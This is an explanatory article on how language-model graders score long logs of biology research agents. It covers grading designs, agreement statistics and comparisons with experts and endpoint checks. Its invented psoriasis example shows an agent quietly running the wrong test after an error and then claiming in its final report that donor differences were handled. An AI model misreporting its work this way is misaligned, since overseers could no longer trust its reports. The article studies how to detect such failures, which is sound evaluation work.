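# Language-model graders for long logs of biology agents

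## What a model grader is asked to do with a biology agent's log

An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. It writes a message or some code, a computer runs the code, and the output goes back to the model for the next step. Biologists and AI developers now test such agents on real research work, such as using sequencing data to find which cells a disease affects. Every test leaves a log, the full record of the run. Often a second language model, the model grader, reads the log of the first (the source model) and scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria usually written by experts.

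*Counsel* (2026), a data set for testing model graders, defines a log as an ordered list of messages containing the user's requests, the agent's own text, its tool calls and the tools' output. *AgentLens* (2026), which deals with coding agents, includes only the tool calls and the environment's responses. Biology agents mostly use a programmer's tools. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) asked agents to redo 20 published computational studies from the raw data, and gave them a command line, Python, a text editor, a form for requesting web access and a command for submitting the result. The average attempt took 695 turns, 6.8 hours and 102 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Most of those tokens are repeats, because the software sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every turn. The log itself is therefore far shorter than the total suggests, though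 still very long. Other biology logs are shorter. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) introduced SpatialBench-Long, a test on data about where cells sit in tissue, and reported averages of 9 to 61 turns, depending on the model that produced the log.

### An invented run

Eight volunteers give blood, four with psoriasis and four without, and a laboratory measures which genes are active in each of 30,000 cells. The agent has to identify the type of immune cell whose gene activity differs most between the two groups. Its log might look like this.

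| Step | What the log holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The task, a table of gene counts, and a table giving each cell's donor and group |
| 2–9 | Searches for genes that mark each type of immune cell, and the text of two review articles |
| 10–34 | Code that discards damaged cells, normalises the counts and sorts the cells into 11 clusters |
| 35 | A table of the most active genes in each cluster. For cluster 4 it lists NKG7, GZMB, CD3D and CD8B, and the agent labels the cluster "natural killer cells" |
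| 36–60 | Similar tables and plots for the other clusters |
| 61 | Code that adds up the counts donor by donor, followed by an error message: no column named "donor" |
| 62 | One line of code, without comment, that runs the statistical test on the individual cells instead |
| 63–80 | A table of 412 significant genes in cluster 4, and plots |
| 81 | The final claim: natural killer cells differ most, with 412 genes significant after correction for multiple testing and "differences between donors taken into account" |

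Suppose the first rubric item is whether the agent reports significance after correction for multiple testing. When an analysis tests thousands of genes, some will look significant by chance, and the correction accounts for this. The grader can judge this item from step 81 alone, and needs to do little more than recognise a phrase.

Another criterion is whether the comparison treats donors, rather than cells, as the independent samples. Cells from one person resemble each other, so 30,000 cells from eight people provide far fewer than 30,000 independent observations, and a test that treats every cell as independent will find far too many significant genes. The evidence is the line at step 62, and the final claim suggests the opposite of what that line shows. A grader has to find the line and recognise it as a test on cells. It also has to make sure that no later step repeated the comparison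 by donor. This check is easy to overlook, and it requires reading the rest of the log.

Under the rubric, the grader also checks whether the cell labels fit the marker genes. It can get this wrong even when it has the right table. NKG7 and GZMB are active in both natural killer cells and killer T cells, while CD3D and CD8B point to T cells. If an agent labels a cluster with all four genes active as natural killer cells, the label is wrong, but the code still runs without an error and the log doesn't contain anything about this distinction.

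Phylo, a company that builds biology agents, describes a similar hypothetical case in *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026), where the plot is clean and the interpretation confident, but the log shows, deep inside it, that the agent used the wrong normalisation. In *scBench-Long*, a companion benchmark on single-cell data, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) count preserving donor structure among their "chokepoints", the decisions that any sound analysis has to get right. They also found real logs in which source models relied on textbook marker genes when the data called for a different conclusion. A grader trained on much the same textbooks could well make the same mistake.

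### Why use a grader at all

Researchers use models to grade biology agents' logs mostly because there is too much for people to grade. The single-cell benchmark of Diks and colleagues produced 1,068 logs. At an hour per log, which is only a guess, one biologist would need 27 working weeks. For *BIABench*, a test on microscope images, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) had an expert cell biologist check 20 runs against a total of 1,273 criteria, or about 64 per run. Their main comparison has 13 combinations of model and software, each run three times on each of 16 tasks, which would take close to 40,000 decisions at the same rate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) estimate that even their nonexpert human graders cost more than a thousand times as much as a model grader that was at least as accurate on essays and long-form biology answers.

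Some tasks don't need a model grader. If the psoriasis task had required one label from a fixed list of cell types, a program could compare "natural killer cell" with the correct answer and fail the run without opening the log. Evaluators tend to prefer this kind of endpoint check where they can build one, because the same answer always gets the same score. Both LatchBio benchmarks, spatial and single-cell, use endpoint checks. Koch and colleagues check whole files instead. Their program measures how well the agent's gene lists, tables and labels match the published ones, and passes a file at 0.80, a threshold they set after experts had rated 25 files.

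Checking the final answer by program has drawbacks. Koch and colleagues had to prescribe the method for each analysis, because a valid alternative could produce a different file and fail. The stored answer may also be wrong. Phylo found reference answers in an earlier benchmark that came from running a statistics program on unsuitable input. *BiomniBench*, a test that scores whole logs of biomedical data analysis, points out that a right answer can also come from memory or luck. The check also yields little information when tasks are hard. In the spatial benchmark, only 47 of the 792 logs that went to model graders passed it, and the other 745 got the same failing result whether the agent went wrong at the start or at the last decision. Diks and colleagues considered checking intermediate steps by program too, but specifying the steps risked giving away the solution. They instead had model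 graders score how the agent did the work, and kept this process score separate from the benchmark result.

### Four ways to put a log in front of a grader

In the simplest design, the grader receives the task, the rubric and the whole log in a single call and returns a score for every criterion, as the graders of the spatial benchmark did. Everything has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Dev and colleagues had biology-agent logs of up to tens of thousands of tokens, while Prometheus, an older family of models specialised in grading, could take 4,096. When a log is too long, evaluators may shorten it. Koch and colleagues, who used a model grader only to label how runs failed, gave it a compacted log and the agent's own description of its methods. Compaction that kept the agent's messages but trimmed its code would remove step 62 of the psoriasis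 run.

Evaluators can also make one call per criterion. In *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, each call contains a single criterion, the agent's complete list of actions and every screenshot. The grader checks only one thing at a time but has to process the whole log again for each criterion. This is manageable with MyPCBench's average of 6.5 criteria per task, but would be expensive with the 64 in the microscopy rubrics.

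Because graders lose accuracy as their input grows, some evaluators have them read in segments. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) cuts models' reasoning traces, which are not agent logs, into pieces of at most 2,000 tokens, and the grader labels each piece without seeing the others. In a pilot with pieces of 6,000 tokens, the grader got stuck in a loop in 83% of its responses, compared with 7% at 2,000 tokens. But a grader that sees only one piece can't check it against the rest of the log. If it sees only step 81 of the psoriasis run, for example, it finds a statement that the agent took donors into account and has no reason to doubt it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce this problem for coding agents by splitting the log only at safe points, carrying a memory from one batch to the next, and merging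 the partial judgments at the end.

The remaining design makes the grader an agent that searches the log with tools. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, the grader starts without the log. The software doesn't let it open any evidence until it has written a plan, and its instructions tell it to investigate wherever the agent's account lacks detail. *WeaveBench* (2026), also on computer use, lets the grader open the files the agent delivered too. This matters because some evidence never enters a log, which is the central argument for such graders in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026). With the psoriasis data, a grader could rerun the comparison by donor and see how many of the 412 genes remain.

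A grader that can revisit evidence in the log still has to choose to do so. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues that larger context windows do not necessarily make long logs easier to analyse, and that the grader must search for evidence relevant to the diagnosis. But *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tested graders with and without tools on long computer-use logs, concludes that being able to revisit evidence is not enough.

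### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It is the easiest figure to report and to misread. For example, two graders might judge 100 logs, of which 10 reach the correct result.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct logs passed (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Wrong logs passed (of 90) | 0 | 8 |
| Percentage agreement with the truth | 90% | 90% |
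| False-pass rate | 0% | 9% |
| False-fail rate | 100% | 20% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Grader A gives every log a failing grade. It could do this without reading any of them, and it is still correct in 90 of 100 cases.

A grader's false-pass rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts, and its false-fail rate is the share of correct work that it rejects. Both rates depend on the choice of denominator, so readers should check which one is used. For example, Grader B accepts only 9% of the wrong logs, but half of the 16 logs it passes are wrong because wrong logs are so common.

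Kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the grader's labels and the true labels are "pass". Grader A never gives a pass, and 10% of the true labels are passes, so chance agreement is 0 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90 = 0.90. Its observed agreement is also 0.90, so its kappa is zero. For Grader B, chance agreement is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772, which gives a kappa of 0.56. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

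Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the mix of cases. If half the logs were correct and Grader B kept exactly the same error rates, its kappa would rise to 0.71. Comparing kappas across benchmarks is therefore risky, but percentage agreement alone is worse. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (2025) reports about 94% agreement between experts and model graders on a subset of its tasks, which is hard to interpret without knowing how much agreement to expect by chance.

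Many graders give a score instead of a verdict. Correlation measures whether the grader's scores and an expert's rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. It doesn't reflect leniency, so a grader that always gives 20 points more than the expert has a correlation of 1. Leniency does affect normalised mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's, divided by the length of the scale so that tests with different scales can be compared. The lowest error that Dev and colleagues obtained on biology-agent logs was 0.038, a little under a quarter of a point on their scale of 0 to 6.

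AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Grader A's AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. AUC is calculated without a pass mark, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

### Three questions that look like one

Calling graders reliable can mean that they agree with each other, that they agree with experts, or that their scores track whether results are correct. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. In the psoriasis run, for example, four graders could agree perfectly and all be wrong because they trusted the sentence about donors at step 81.

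On the spatial benchmark, four model graders scored the same logs, and Diks and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.93 between pairs of graders. The correlation between the graders' mean score and the endpoint check was only 0.24, partly because correlation with a yes-or-no result stays low when successes are rare. The AUC was 0.79, so a successful log outscored a failed one about four times in five. That is useful for ranking logs, but much less accurate than the agreement between graders might suggest. Results on single-cell logs were similar, with a correlation of 0.90 between graders and an AUC of 0.77.

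Even a grader that matched an expert perfectly could leave open whether the agent's results were correct. On the microscopy runs, Pan and colleagues measured 87% agreement between their model grader and the expert on single criteria, with a kappa of 0.67. But the process scores they computed from the expert's own labels had a correlation of −0.03 with the correctness of the agent's cell measurements. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate relation in either direction.

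Koch and colleagues gave their grader the endpoint results together with the log. They report that source models whose runs received more failure labels had lower endpoint scores, with a rank correlation of −0.92 across 13 models. Because the grader had seen the results, this correlation cannot show that it would have recognised the failed runs from the logs alone.

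## Comparisons with expert graders

Dev and colleagues compared model graders with biologists on 70 agent logs from a RAND test called TwistDNA. In this test, an agent has to order a DNA sequence through the programming interface of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA. RAND has not published the tasks or the rubric, because people could misuse them. Seven models produced the logs, making ten attempts each. Three biologists with doctorates divided the logs among themselves and scored each one from 0 to 6 for how well the agent had carried out the order. Language models then scored the same logs with the same rubric.

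GPT-4.1's scores were closest to the biologists', with a normalised error of 0.038, or 0.23 points per log. The baseline, a much smaller model called GPT-4.1 nano, had an error of 0.129, or 0.77 points per log. Over all 70 logs, GPT-4.1 was off by a total of 16 points and nano by 54. If all scores were whole points, which is consistent with the published figures, GPT-4.1 must have matched the biologist's score exactly on at least 54 of the 70 logs.

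The agreement is close, probably partly because the task is easier to grade. When an agent places an order through a programming interface, the company's system replies, and a grader can often tell from the reply whether the step worked. That takes less judgement than grading the psoriasis run, where the grader has to notice that one line of code runs the wrong statistical test.

### Five ways to instruct a grader

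Dev and colleagues also wanted to know whether more elaborate instructions make a grader more accurate, and tried five methods.

With a plain rubric, the grader receives the task, the log and the experts' original rubric, and returns one score in a single call. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric and adds an invented expert persona, explicit decision rules and worked examples. The list-of-items method makes a separate call to score each requirement in the rubric 0 or 1, then adds up the scores. In criteria decomposition, a language model splits a broad rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria. Dev and colleagues used this method only outside biology, on school essays and on answers to harmful requests. Prompt optimisation uses DSPy, a software package that tries many versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice examples.

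On the TwistDNA logs, the normalised errors were:

| Grader | Plain rubric | List of items | Metaprompting | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.133 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0.045 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.076 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.188 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.105 | 0.131 | 0.214 | 0.198 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.129 | – | – | – |

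The plain rubric did best for every grader except Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was slightly more accurate with the rewritten one.

Dev and colleagues suspect that rewriting a rubric adds noise. The rewritten biology rubrics are private, but the rewritten essay rubric is public and contains rules that the experts never wrote. For example, it gives the lowest score to any essay under 50 words, while the original has no rule about length. This made little difference on the essays, but metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error on answers to harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.436.

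It is less clear why the list of items did worse on logs than the plain rubric. The steps of an order probably depend on each other, so a grader that misreads one step may repeat the mistake when it answers a separate question about the next one.

Prompt optimisation needs practice examples with known scores, and expert-scored examples were scarce. Dev and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 write artificial examples, each aimed at a particular score. A second model, o4-mini, scored them, and the software kept only those whose score matched the intended one. An expert then reviewed the set and corrected any wrong scores. Dev and colleagues explain the poor results by suggesting that instructions tuned on artificial examples may suit those examples but fail on real logs.

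The results for prompt optimisation also look odd because four different models have the same error of 0.188. In the report's significance tests, their average differences from the baseline and the standard errors also match to four decimal places. Models that judged 70 logs separately would be very unlikely to produce identical statistics. The statistics would be identical if all four models gave every log the same score, perhaps because the optimised instructions pushed them towards one verdict, or because the software entered a default when it couldn't read their replies. Dev and colleagues don't comment on the pattern, so this is only an inference.

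A grader that gave every log the same score without reading it would differ from the biologists' scores by only 1.1 points on average, because most logs have similar scores. If this figure is correct, it provides a baseline that the report otherwise lacks. GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric removes 80% of the 1.1-point error, but nano removes only a third. A different fixed score might come closer to the biologists' scores, which would make nano's advantage even smaller.

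### Written answers and graders without biology training

BioTAQ, the other biology test in the RAND report, uses written answers rather than agent logs. Mistral-7B, a small and now old model, wrote all 48 answers, which respond to questions about specialised biology techniques. Three biologists with doctorates scored each answer against a list of 1 to 22 required items, and the language-model graders had to match their average score.

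GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric had an error of 0.120 on the BioTAQ answers, three times its error on the TwistDNA logs. Normalised error depends on the length of the scale, and some BioTAQ questions have a very short one, so this difference does not mean that logs are easier to grade than answers. If a question's list has only one item, one mistake gives an error of 1.0, while a one-point mistake on TwistDNA's scale gives an error of 0.17.

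The list-of-items method worked better on these answers than on the logs, at least for weaker graders. It cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1's error was slightly higher with the method, at 0.144, though the difference is within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues think small models, unlike larger ones, struggle to apply many criteria at once. Asking about one item at a time might therefore suit a benchmark with long rubrics and a cheap grader, but the BioTAQ results come from 48 answers and are little evidence of how well this would work on long logs.

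Three research assistants at RAND, none with more than introductory college biology, graded the same 48 answers with the same rubric. Their average error was 0.187. GPT-4.1's was 0.053 lower in a simple comparison and 0.015 lower after adjusting for differences between individual graders. The adjusted difference is not statistically significant. But Dev and colleagues calculated that their sample could reliably detect only differences of 0.080 or more, so the pilot can't establish that GPT-4.1 and the assistants were equally accurate either.

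The research assistants had almost no training, but they came fairly close to the experts because the experts had already written down what a good answer must contain. A grader needs less knowledge of biology with a rubric this specific, since much of the work is recognising whether an item is present.

Each research assistant took about four hours and cost $240, while GPT-4.1 graded the full set in 16 seconds for 16 cents. These figures exclude the time and cost of the expert scores, which were needed to measure the accuracy of both the assistants and the model.

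The report has no comparison with nonexperts on the TwistDNA logs, and its evidence on logs is limited in other ways. Every log is about ordering DNA. The ten attempts by each source model probably resemble each other, so the 70 logs amount to fewer than 70 independent tests. The graders are also old by the standards of late 2026. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, because they were slower, more expensive and gave less repeatable results. Newer graders may well do better.

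### One biologist and 1,273 criteria

For the microscopy benchmark of Pan and colleagues, the 87% agreement mentioned above between the model grader and a cell biologist is based on 20 runs covering all 16 tasks. The runs came from six agents that all used the same source model.

The biologist, one of the paper's authors, graded copies of the run folders that left out the grader's decisions. The biologist could answer yes, no or skip, and was told to answer "no" if the agent claimed to have done something but left no trace of it. The biologist skipped 188 criteria, either because the folder held too little evidence or the criterion did not apply.

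The grader, Claude Sonnet 5, judged two criteria per call. It never saw a complete log. For each run, it received the agent's scripts and reports, up to eight figures, and the beginning and end of the transcript, cut to 12,000 characters in total (roughly 3,000 tokens). The comparison of biology runs is therefore mostly about the files that the agents produced.

On the 922 criteria that both decided, the grader failed 48 of the 671 that the biologist had passed, a false-fail rate of 7%. It passed 68 of the 251 that the biologist had failed, a false-pass rate of 27%. A grader that passed everything would have reached 73% agreement on the same criteria. The results varied widely by topic:

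| Group of criteria | Agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the input | 98% | 0.87 | 21% |
| Statistics and plots | 88% | 0.75 | 9% |
| Task-specific criteria | 89% | 0.72 | 13% |
| Measurement | 90% | 0.69 | 18% |
| Reporting to the user | 84% | 0.61 | 12% |
| Visualisation | 83% | 0.58 | 37% |
| Choice and use of tools | 77% | 0.47 | 50% |

The grader did worst at judging how agents chose and used their tools, where it passed half of what the biologist had failed. One criterion in this group is whether the agent estimated its settings from the images instead of using fixed defaults. The biologist failed 13 of 19 runs on this criterion, and the grader agreed with the biologist on only a quarter of the runs that both decided. Pan and colleagues write that the grader tends to give credit for such things based on the agent's own account.

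The rubric also assigns a severity to each criterion. The grader and the biologist agreed on 97% of the 221 critical ones, but mainly because nearly every run passed them. The biologist found eight critical failures, and the grader caught four of them. With so few failures, the kappa of 0.52 is very uncertain (95% interval 0.16 to 0.77).

These figures leave out the criteria that the grader left undecided, about a fifth of the total. The biologist could decide 163 of those, often by opening files that the software had not passed to the grader, and marked 67 as failures. So the grader skipped a disproportionate number of failures. Including these 67, the biologist found 318 failures in the 20 runs, and the grader flagged 183 of them, or 58%. This figure matters more than the 87% to a developer who wants to know what went wrong in a run.

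How many criteria the grader skips also depends on the source agent's software. Some agents save every script they write, while one that works through a graphical interface left a script in only 6% of its runs. The process score leaves out undecided criteria, so an agent that keeps poor records is scored on fewer criteria and may have failed some of those left out.

### From single criteria to whole runs

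Pan and colleagues computed a process score for each run from the biologist's labels, and these scores had a correlation of only 0.54 with the grader's. That is surprisingly low for two graders who agree on 87% of individual criteria. The correlation is probably low because the runs differ so little. The grader gave almost no run a process score below 0.5. An average run had 46 criteria that both the grader and the biologist decided, and they disagreed on about six. Some of these disagreements cancel out, but the rest may change a run's score by as much as the real differences between runs. The correlation rose to 0.66 when Pan and colleagues used only the criteria that both had decided.

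The grader's process scores averaged only 0.02 higher than the biologist's. A benchmark could therefore get the average for a large group of runs about right and still rank individual runs incorrectly.

These figures aren't enough to rank TwistDNA against the microscopy benchmark. Dev and colleagues give no correlation or kappa for their logs, and the average error can be small even when the correlation is modest, if most logs have similar scores.

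The biologist's process scores had almost no correlation with the correctness of the measurements (−0.03), and a better grader would not change that. Five of the 20 runs had almost entirely wrong results, with outcome scores below 0.1, yet the biologist gave them process scores between 0.74 and 0.82.

Much of this comes from the rubric's criteria. Runs most often failed the criteria about presentation; all 20 lacked a gallery comparing different settings, and 17 lacked a draft figure legend. The runs failed 44% of minor criteria but only 4% of critical ones, so the differences between runs reflect reporting habits more than scientific mistakes. Pan and colleagues tried to fix this by reweighting the criteria, but the correlation stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 even when they counted only the critical criteria or only the task-specific ones.

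Another possible reason is that the biologist's copies of the run folders did not contain the raw images, which were too large to include. Without them, it is hard to notice that an agent has merged neighbouring cells or set a threshold too high, unless one of the agent's figures shows the problem.

The grader's process scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the outcome on the same 20 runs. This is higher than the biologist's correlation, but the difference could easily be chance, because the 95% interval for the biologist's runs from −0.48 to 0.31.

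None of this affects BIABench's ranking of agents, which uses only the endpoint check. BiomniBench's scores, by contrast, come entirely from a model grader with expert-written rubrics, which Pan and colleagues describe as validated. If such a grader puts runs in the wrong order, BiomniBench has no endpoint check to correct the ranking.

### How often experts agree with each other

Experts make mistakes too, which limits how closely any grader can match them. Suppose two biologists each independently give the wrong verdict on 10% of criteria. They would both be right on 81% of criteria and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. A grader that never made a mistake would agree with either of them on only 90%.

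An agreement of 87% with one biologist can therefore mean quite different things. If the biologist is wrong 10% of the time, the grader is wrong only about 4% of the time. If the biologist is wrong 1% of the time, the grader is wrong about 12% of the time. (This again assumes independent mistakes. If the biologist and the grader tend to make the same ones, both error rates are higher than the agreement suggests.)

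A similar limit applies to scores. If two equally reliable experts' scores have a correlation of 0.6, even a perfect grader's expected correlation with either expert is only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. The correlation of 0.54 on the microscopy runs would look much better compared with a maximum of 0.77 than with 1.

This limit is unknown for biology logs. Pan and colleagues used only one biologist, and each TwistDNA log has a score from only one of the three experts. In BioTAQ, three experts scored each answer, but Dev and colleagues report only how far the graders were from the experts' average. Pan and colleagues could have measured the limit by having a second biologist score the same 20 microscopy runs.

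It would also help identify badly worded criteria. If two biologists often disagree about a criterion, the wording is probably at fault, and a better grader won't help. The biologist skipped 13 of the 105 microscopy criteria in at least half of the runs where they came up. One of these is whether the agent respected the user's restrictions on tools, which makes no sense if the user didn't set any.

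### Higher agreement on everyday tasks

Two studies of agents that do everyday tasks measured both kinds of agreement, and their numbers are higher.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that act on a user's photos and screenshots, for instance by working out quantities from product pictures and filling a shopping cart. Three annotators independently passed or failed the same 100 complete logs, with an average kappa of 0.78 between pairs of annotators. The model grader, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched the majority verdict on 86 logs, for a kappa of 0.71.

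Ma and colleagues' grader made mistakes in the opposite direction from those on the microscopy runs. It passed only 2 of the 56 logs that the annotators had failed (4%), but failed 12 of the 44 that they had passed (27%). These rates are almost the reverse of what Pan and colleagues found. The rubric probably explains much of the difference. The grader passes a log only if it meets five conditions, including accurate information and no unwanted side effects, so a doubt about any one of them is enough to fail the log. Ma and colleagues also chose this grader over two others partly because it gave the fewest false passes. A grader's strictness thus seems to depend a good deal on how the evaluator sets up the grading.

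*ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Its agents do office, travel, finance and similar tasks with simulated online services. The grader gives each turn of a log four scores: whether the agent is pursuing the right goal, how efficient it is, how well it uses information, and whether it checks its results. Three annotators scored 50 turns in the same way, after a practice session on five others. The grader's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the annotators' average and a kappa of 0.85. Agreement among the annotators was 0.87.

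| Study | What the grader scores | Human reference | Kappa between humans | Kappa of grader with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | One criterion of a microscopy run | One biologist | Not measured | 0.67 |
| Ma and colleagues | One complete log of an everyday assistant | Majority of three annotators | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Wu and colleagues | One quality of one turn in an everyday task | Average of three annotators | 0.87 | 0.85 |

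Wu and colleagues conclude from these figures that their grader performs about as well as an individual annotator. This is somewhat generous, because the human kappa measures agreement between two people, while the grader's kappa measures agreement with a combined verdict, in which some individual mistakes have cancelled out. In the earlier example of annotators who are wrong 10% of the time, two of them would agree on 82% of cases, but a fourth annotator of the same quality would agree with the majority of the other three on 88%. A grader as good as a person should therefore score higher against the combined verdict than the annotators do against each other, but in both studies it scored lower.

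Even so, the kappa of 0.85 on single turns is well above the 0.67 on microscopy runs. Much of this difference seems to come from scoring single turns instead of complete logs, and not from the difference between everyday tasks and biology. On complete logs, Ma and colleagues' grader reached only 0.71. With their mix of passes and fails, the microscopy grader's error rates would give a kappa of 0.64, so a gap remains. To judge a single turn, the annotators and the grader needed only the conversation up to that point, and the logs are short. The two tasks that Wu and colleagues describe in full allow at most 14 and 15 turns, while the average BixBench3 attempt took 695.

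Clearer criteria probably help too. For a task on reconciling a month's sales, Wu and colleagues' rubric names the columns to match across three files and gives top marks for checking that the matches and exceptions add up to the total number of transactions. By comparison, one of the critical criteria in the microscopy rubric is "Did the agent select an appropriate strategy for the request?" The microscopy results also support this explanation. The grader agreed with the biologist every time on whether a figure had a scale bar, but only a quarter of the time on whether the agent had estimated its settings from the images. Wu and colleagues' grader may also have had an advantage because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote most of the rubrics, using 40 by human experts as examples.

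It is less clear whether the sampled cases were easier than average. Wu and colleagues drew turns at random, and many turns in such logs are routine, such as opening a file or running a search. High agreement would be unsurprising if most of the sampled turns were routine, but Wu and colleagues do not report how the scores were distributed. Ma and colleagues' sample is split almost evenly between passes and fails, so a grader could not have done well by always giving the same verdict. Pan and colleagues included four tasks twice, among them the benchmark's two lowest-scoring tasks, which may have made their sample harder than average.

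The remaining explanation is that biology logs require knowledge that graders lack, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. On the microscopy runs, agreement was lower for visualisation and reporting, which require little biology, than for statistics and the task-specific criteria. Kappa was highest for understanding the input, which includes whether the agent gave each colour channel the right biological meaning. However, this may be largely due to another criterion in that group, whether the agent checked for overexposed pixels. Almost every run failed this check, and the grader nearly always correctly marked those runs as failing.

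These comparisons may contain too few cases that would expose a gap in a grader's knowledge. The microscopy runs had only eight critical failures, the TwistDNA scores concern completing an order, and the BioTAQ rubrics list what the grader should look for. In the psoriasis run, by contrast, the grader would have to realise from the marker genes that the "natural killer cells" are T cells. None of the four studies reports how often graders catch mistakes of that kind.

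## Comparisons with results a program can check

In the studies above, experts scored only 90 biology logs. An endpoint check costs almost nothing per run, so evaluators can use its results to test model graders on hundreds of logs. LatchBio has done this in its spatial and single-cell benchmarks. Co-founder Kenny Workman (2026) said in a conference talk, *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology*, that the company began by selling data software to biotech and drug companies and now builds benchmarks and agents. Workman is an author of both benchmark papers, and all his co-authors work for LatchBio too, so the same company wrote the tasks, the stored answers and the rubrics, ran the graders and reviewed the logs.

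### Two scores for every log

In both benchmarks, the agent gets a scientific question, raw or nearly raw data and some background on the experiment, but no instructions on method. For the endpoint check, it submits its conclusion in a fixed format, using terms from a supplied list. These terms include cell types, gene programs (sets of genes that are active together) and directions of change.

The people who create each task also write a rubric of chokepoints, after reproducing the result and reading logs from several models. Four model graders score each log against this rubric. To get the process score, Diks and colleagues divide each grader's total by the maximum and average the four results. The graders aren't given the endpoint result, unlike the grader that Koch and colleagues used to label failures.

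The spatial benchmark has 24 tasks. Its graded logs come from 11 source models that each attempted every task three times. The single-cell benchmark has 21 tasks, and 17 combinations of model and software made three attempts each at nearly every task.

| | Spatial | Single-cell |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 792 | 1,068 |
| Runs that passed the endpoint check | 47 (5.9%) | 125 (11.7%) |
| Average correlation between two graders | 0.93 | 0.90 |
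| Average process score of passing runs | 72.2% | 75.9% |
| Average process score of failing runs | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| Correlation of process score with passing | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pass rate in the top tenth by process score | 34.2% | 44% |

Runs that pass the endpoint check clearly get higher process scores than runs that fail it. On the spatial benchmark, a log in the top tenth by process score was almost six times as likely to have passed as the average log, and that tenth held about 26 of the 47 passes. But roughly two thirds of the logs in that tenth still failed the check, so a high process score is not enough reason to accept an answer as correct.

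Workman said in the talk that process scores were not yet well enough established for benchmarking or for training models.

### Why rare success makes the correlation look small

When one of the two measures is pass or fail, the correlation is

correlation = (average of passes − average of failures) / standard deviation of all scores × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that pass. The square root is 0.5 when half the runs pass, but only 0.24 when 5.9% do. Almost all of the variation in process scores is then among failed runs, which the endpoint check treats as identical. If half of the spatial runs had passed, and the scores within each group had kept the same average and spread, the correlation would have been about 0.46.

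At a 5.9% pass rate, the correlation would be only about 0.50 even if every success scored higher than every failure, assuming process scores follow a bell curve. The observed 0.24 is roughly half of that.

The correlation is also a poor way to compare the two benchmarks. It is higher for the single-cell logs mainly because passes were twice as common there. Adjusted to a pass rate of one half, the single-cell correlation would be 0.43, slightly below the spatial figure. The AUC is also lower for the single-cell logs.

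AUC doesn't depend on how common success is, so it is better for comparing benchmarks, but it can overstate how useful a grader is. With an AUC of 0.79, a failure outscores a success about one time in five. Failures outnumbered successes 16 to 1 among the spatial runs, so the average success had about 150 failures ranked above it.

Some of the AUC could also come from differences between tasks. On the single-cell benchmark, one task accounted for 26 of the 125 passes, and five tasks had none. A grader could get a respectable AUC by giving high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones, even if it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

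Diks and colleagues checked this for the spatial logs by subtracting each task's average from the scores. The correlation between process score and success fell only from 0.36 to 0.34 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.51), so the graders pick up some differences between attempts at the same task. These figures are not comparable with the 0.24 because they use a different measure of success. The paper calls this measure the replicate pass rate, but it probably includes credit for partly correct answers, because it is above zero for 275 logs and only 81 logs belong to a set of three attempts with at least one pass.

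### Four graders with the same rubric

Random disagreement between the graders can't explain the weak correlation (0.24) between process scores and results. If any two graders correlate at 0.93, the standard formula for averaging gives the mean of four a reliability of 0.98, so adding more graders of the same kind would barely change the 0.24. The cause must be something that averaging doesn't remove, such as a mistake that all four graders make, a flaw in the rubric or the endpoint check, or a real difference between doing most of an analysis well and getting the right answer.

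The correlation of 0.93 also overstates how precisely the graders can distinguish logs of similar quality. The logs range from very shallow attempts to thorough analyses, and graders can easily agree on which is which. Ranking three attempts by one model at one task is harder. On the single-cell benchmark, the standard deviation averaged 6.3 points across such attempts and 5.5 points across the four graders' scores for a single log, so scores varied almost as much between graders as between attempts. Some of the variation between graders is probably because some are more lenient overall, which does no harm if the same grader scores every log.

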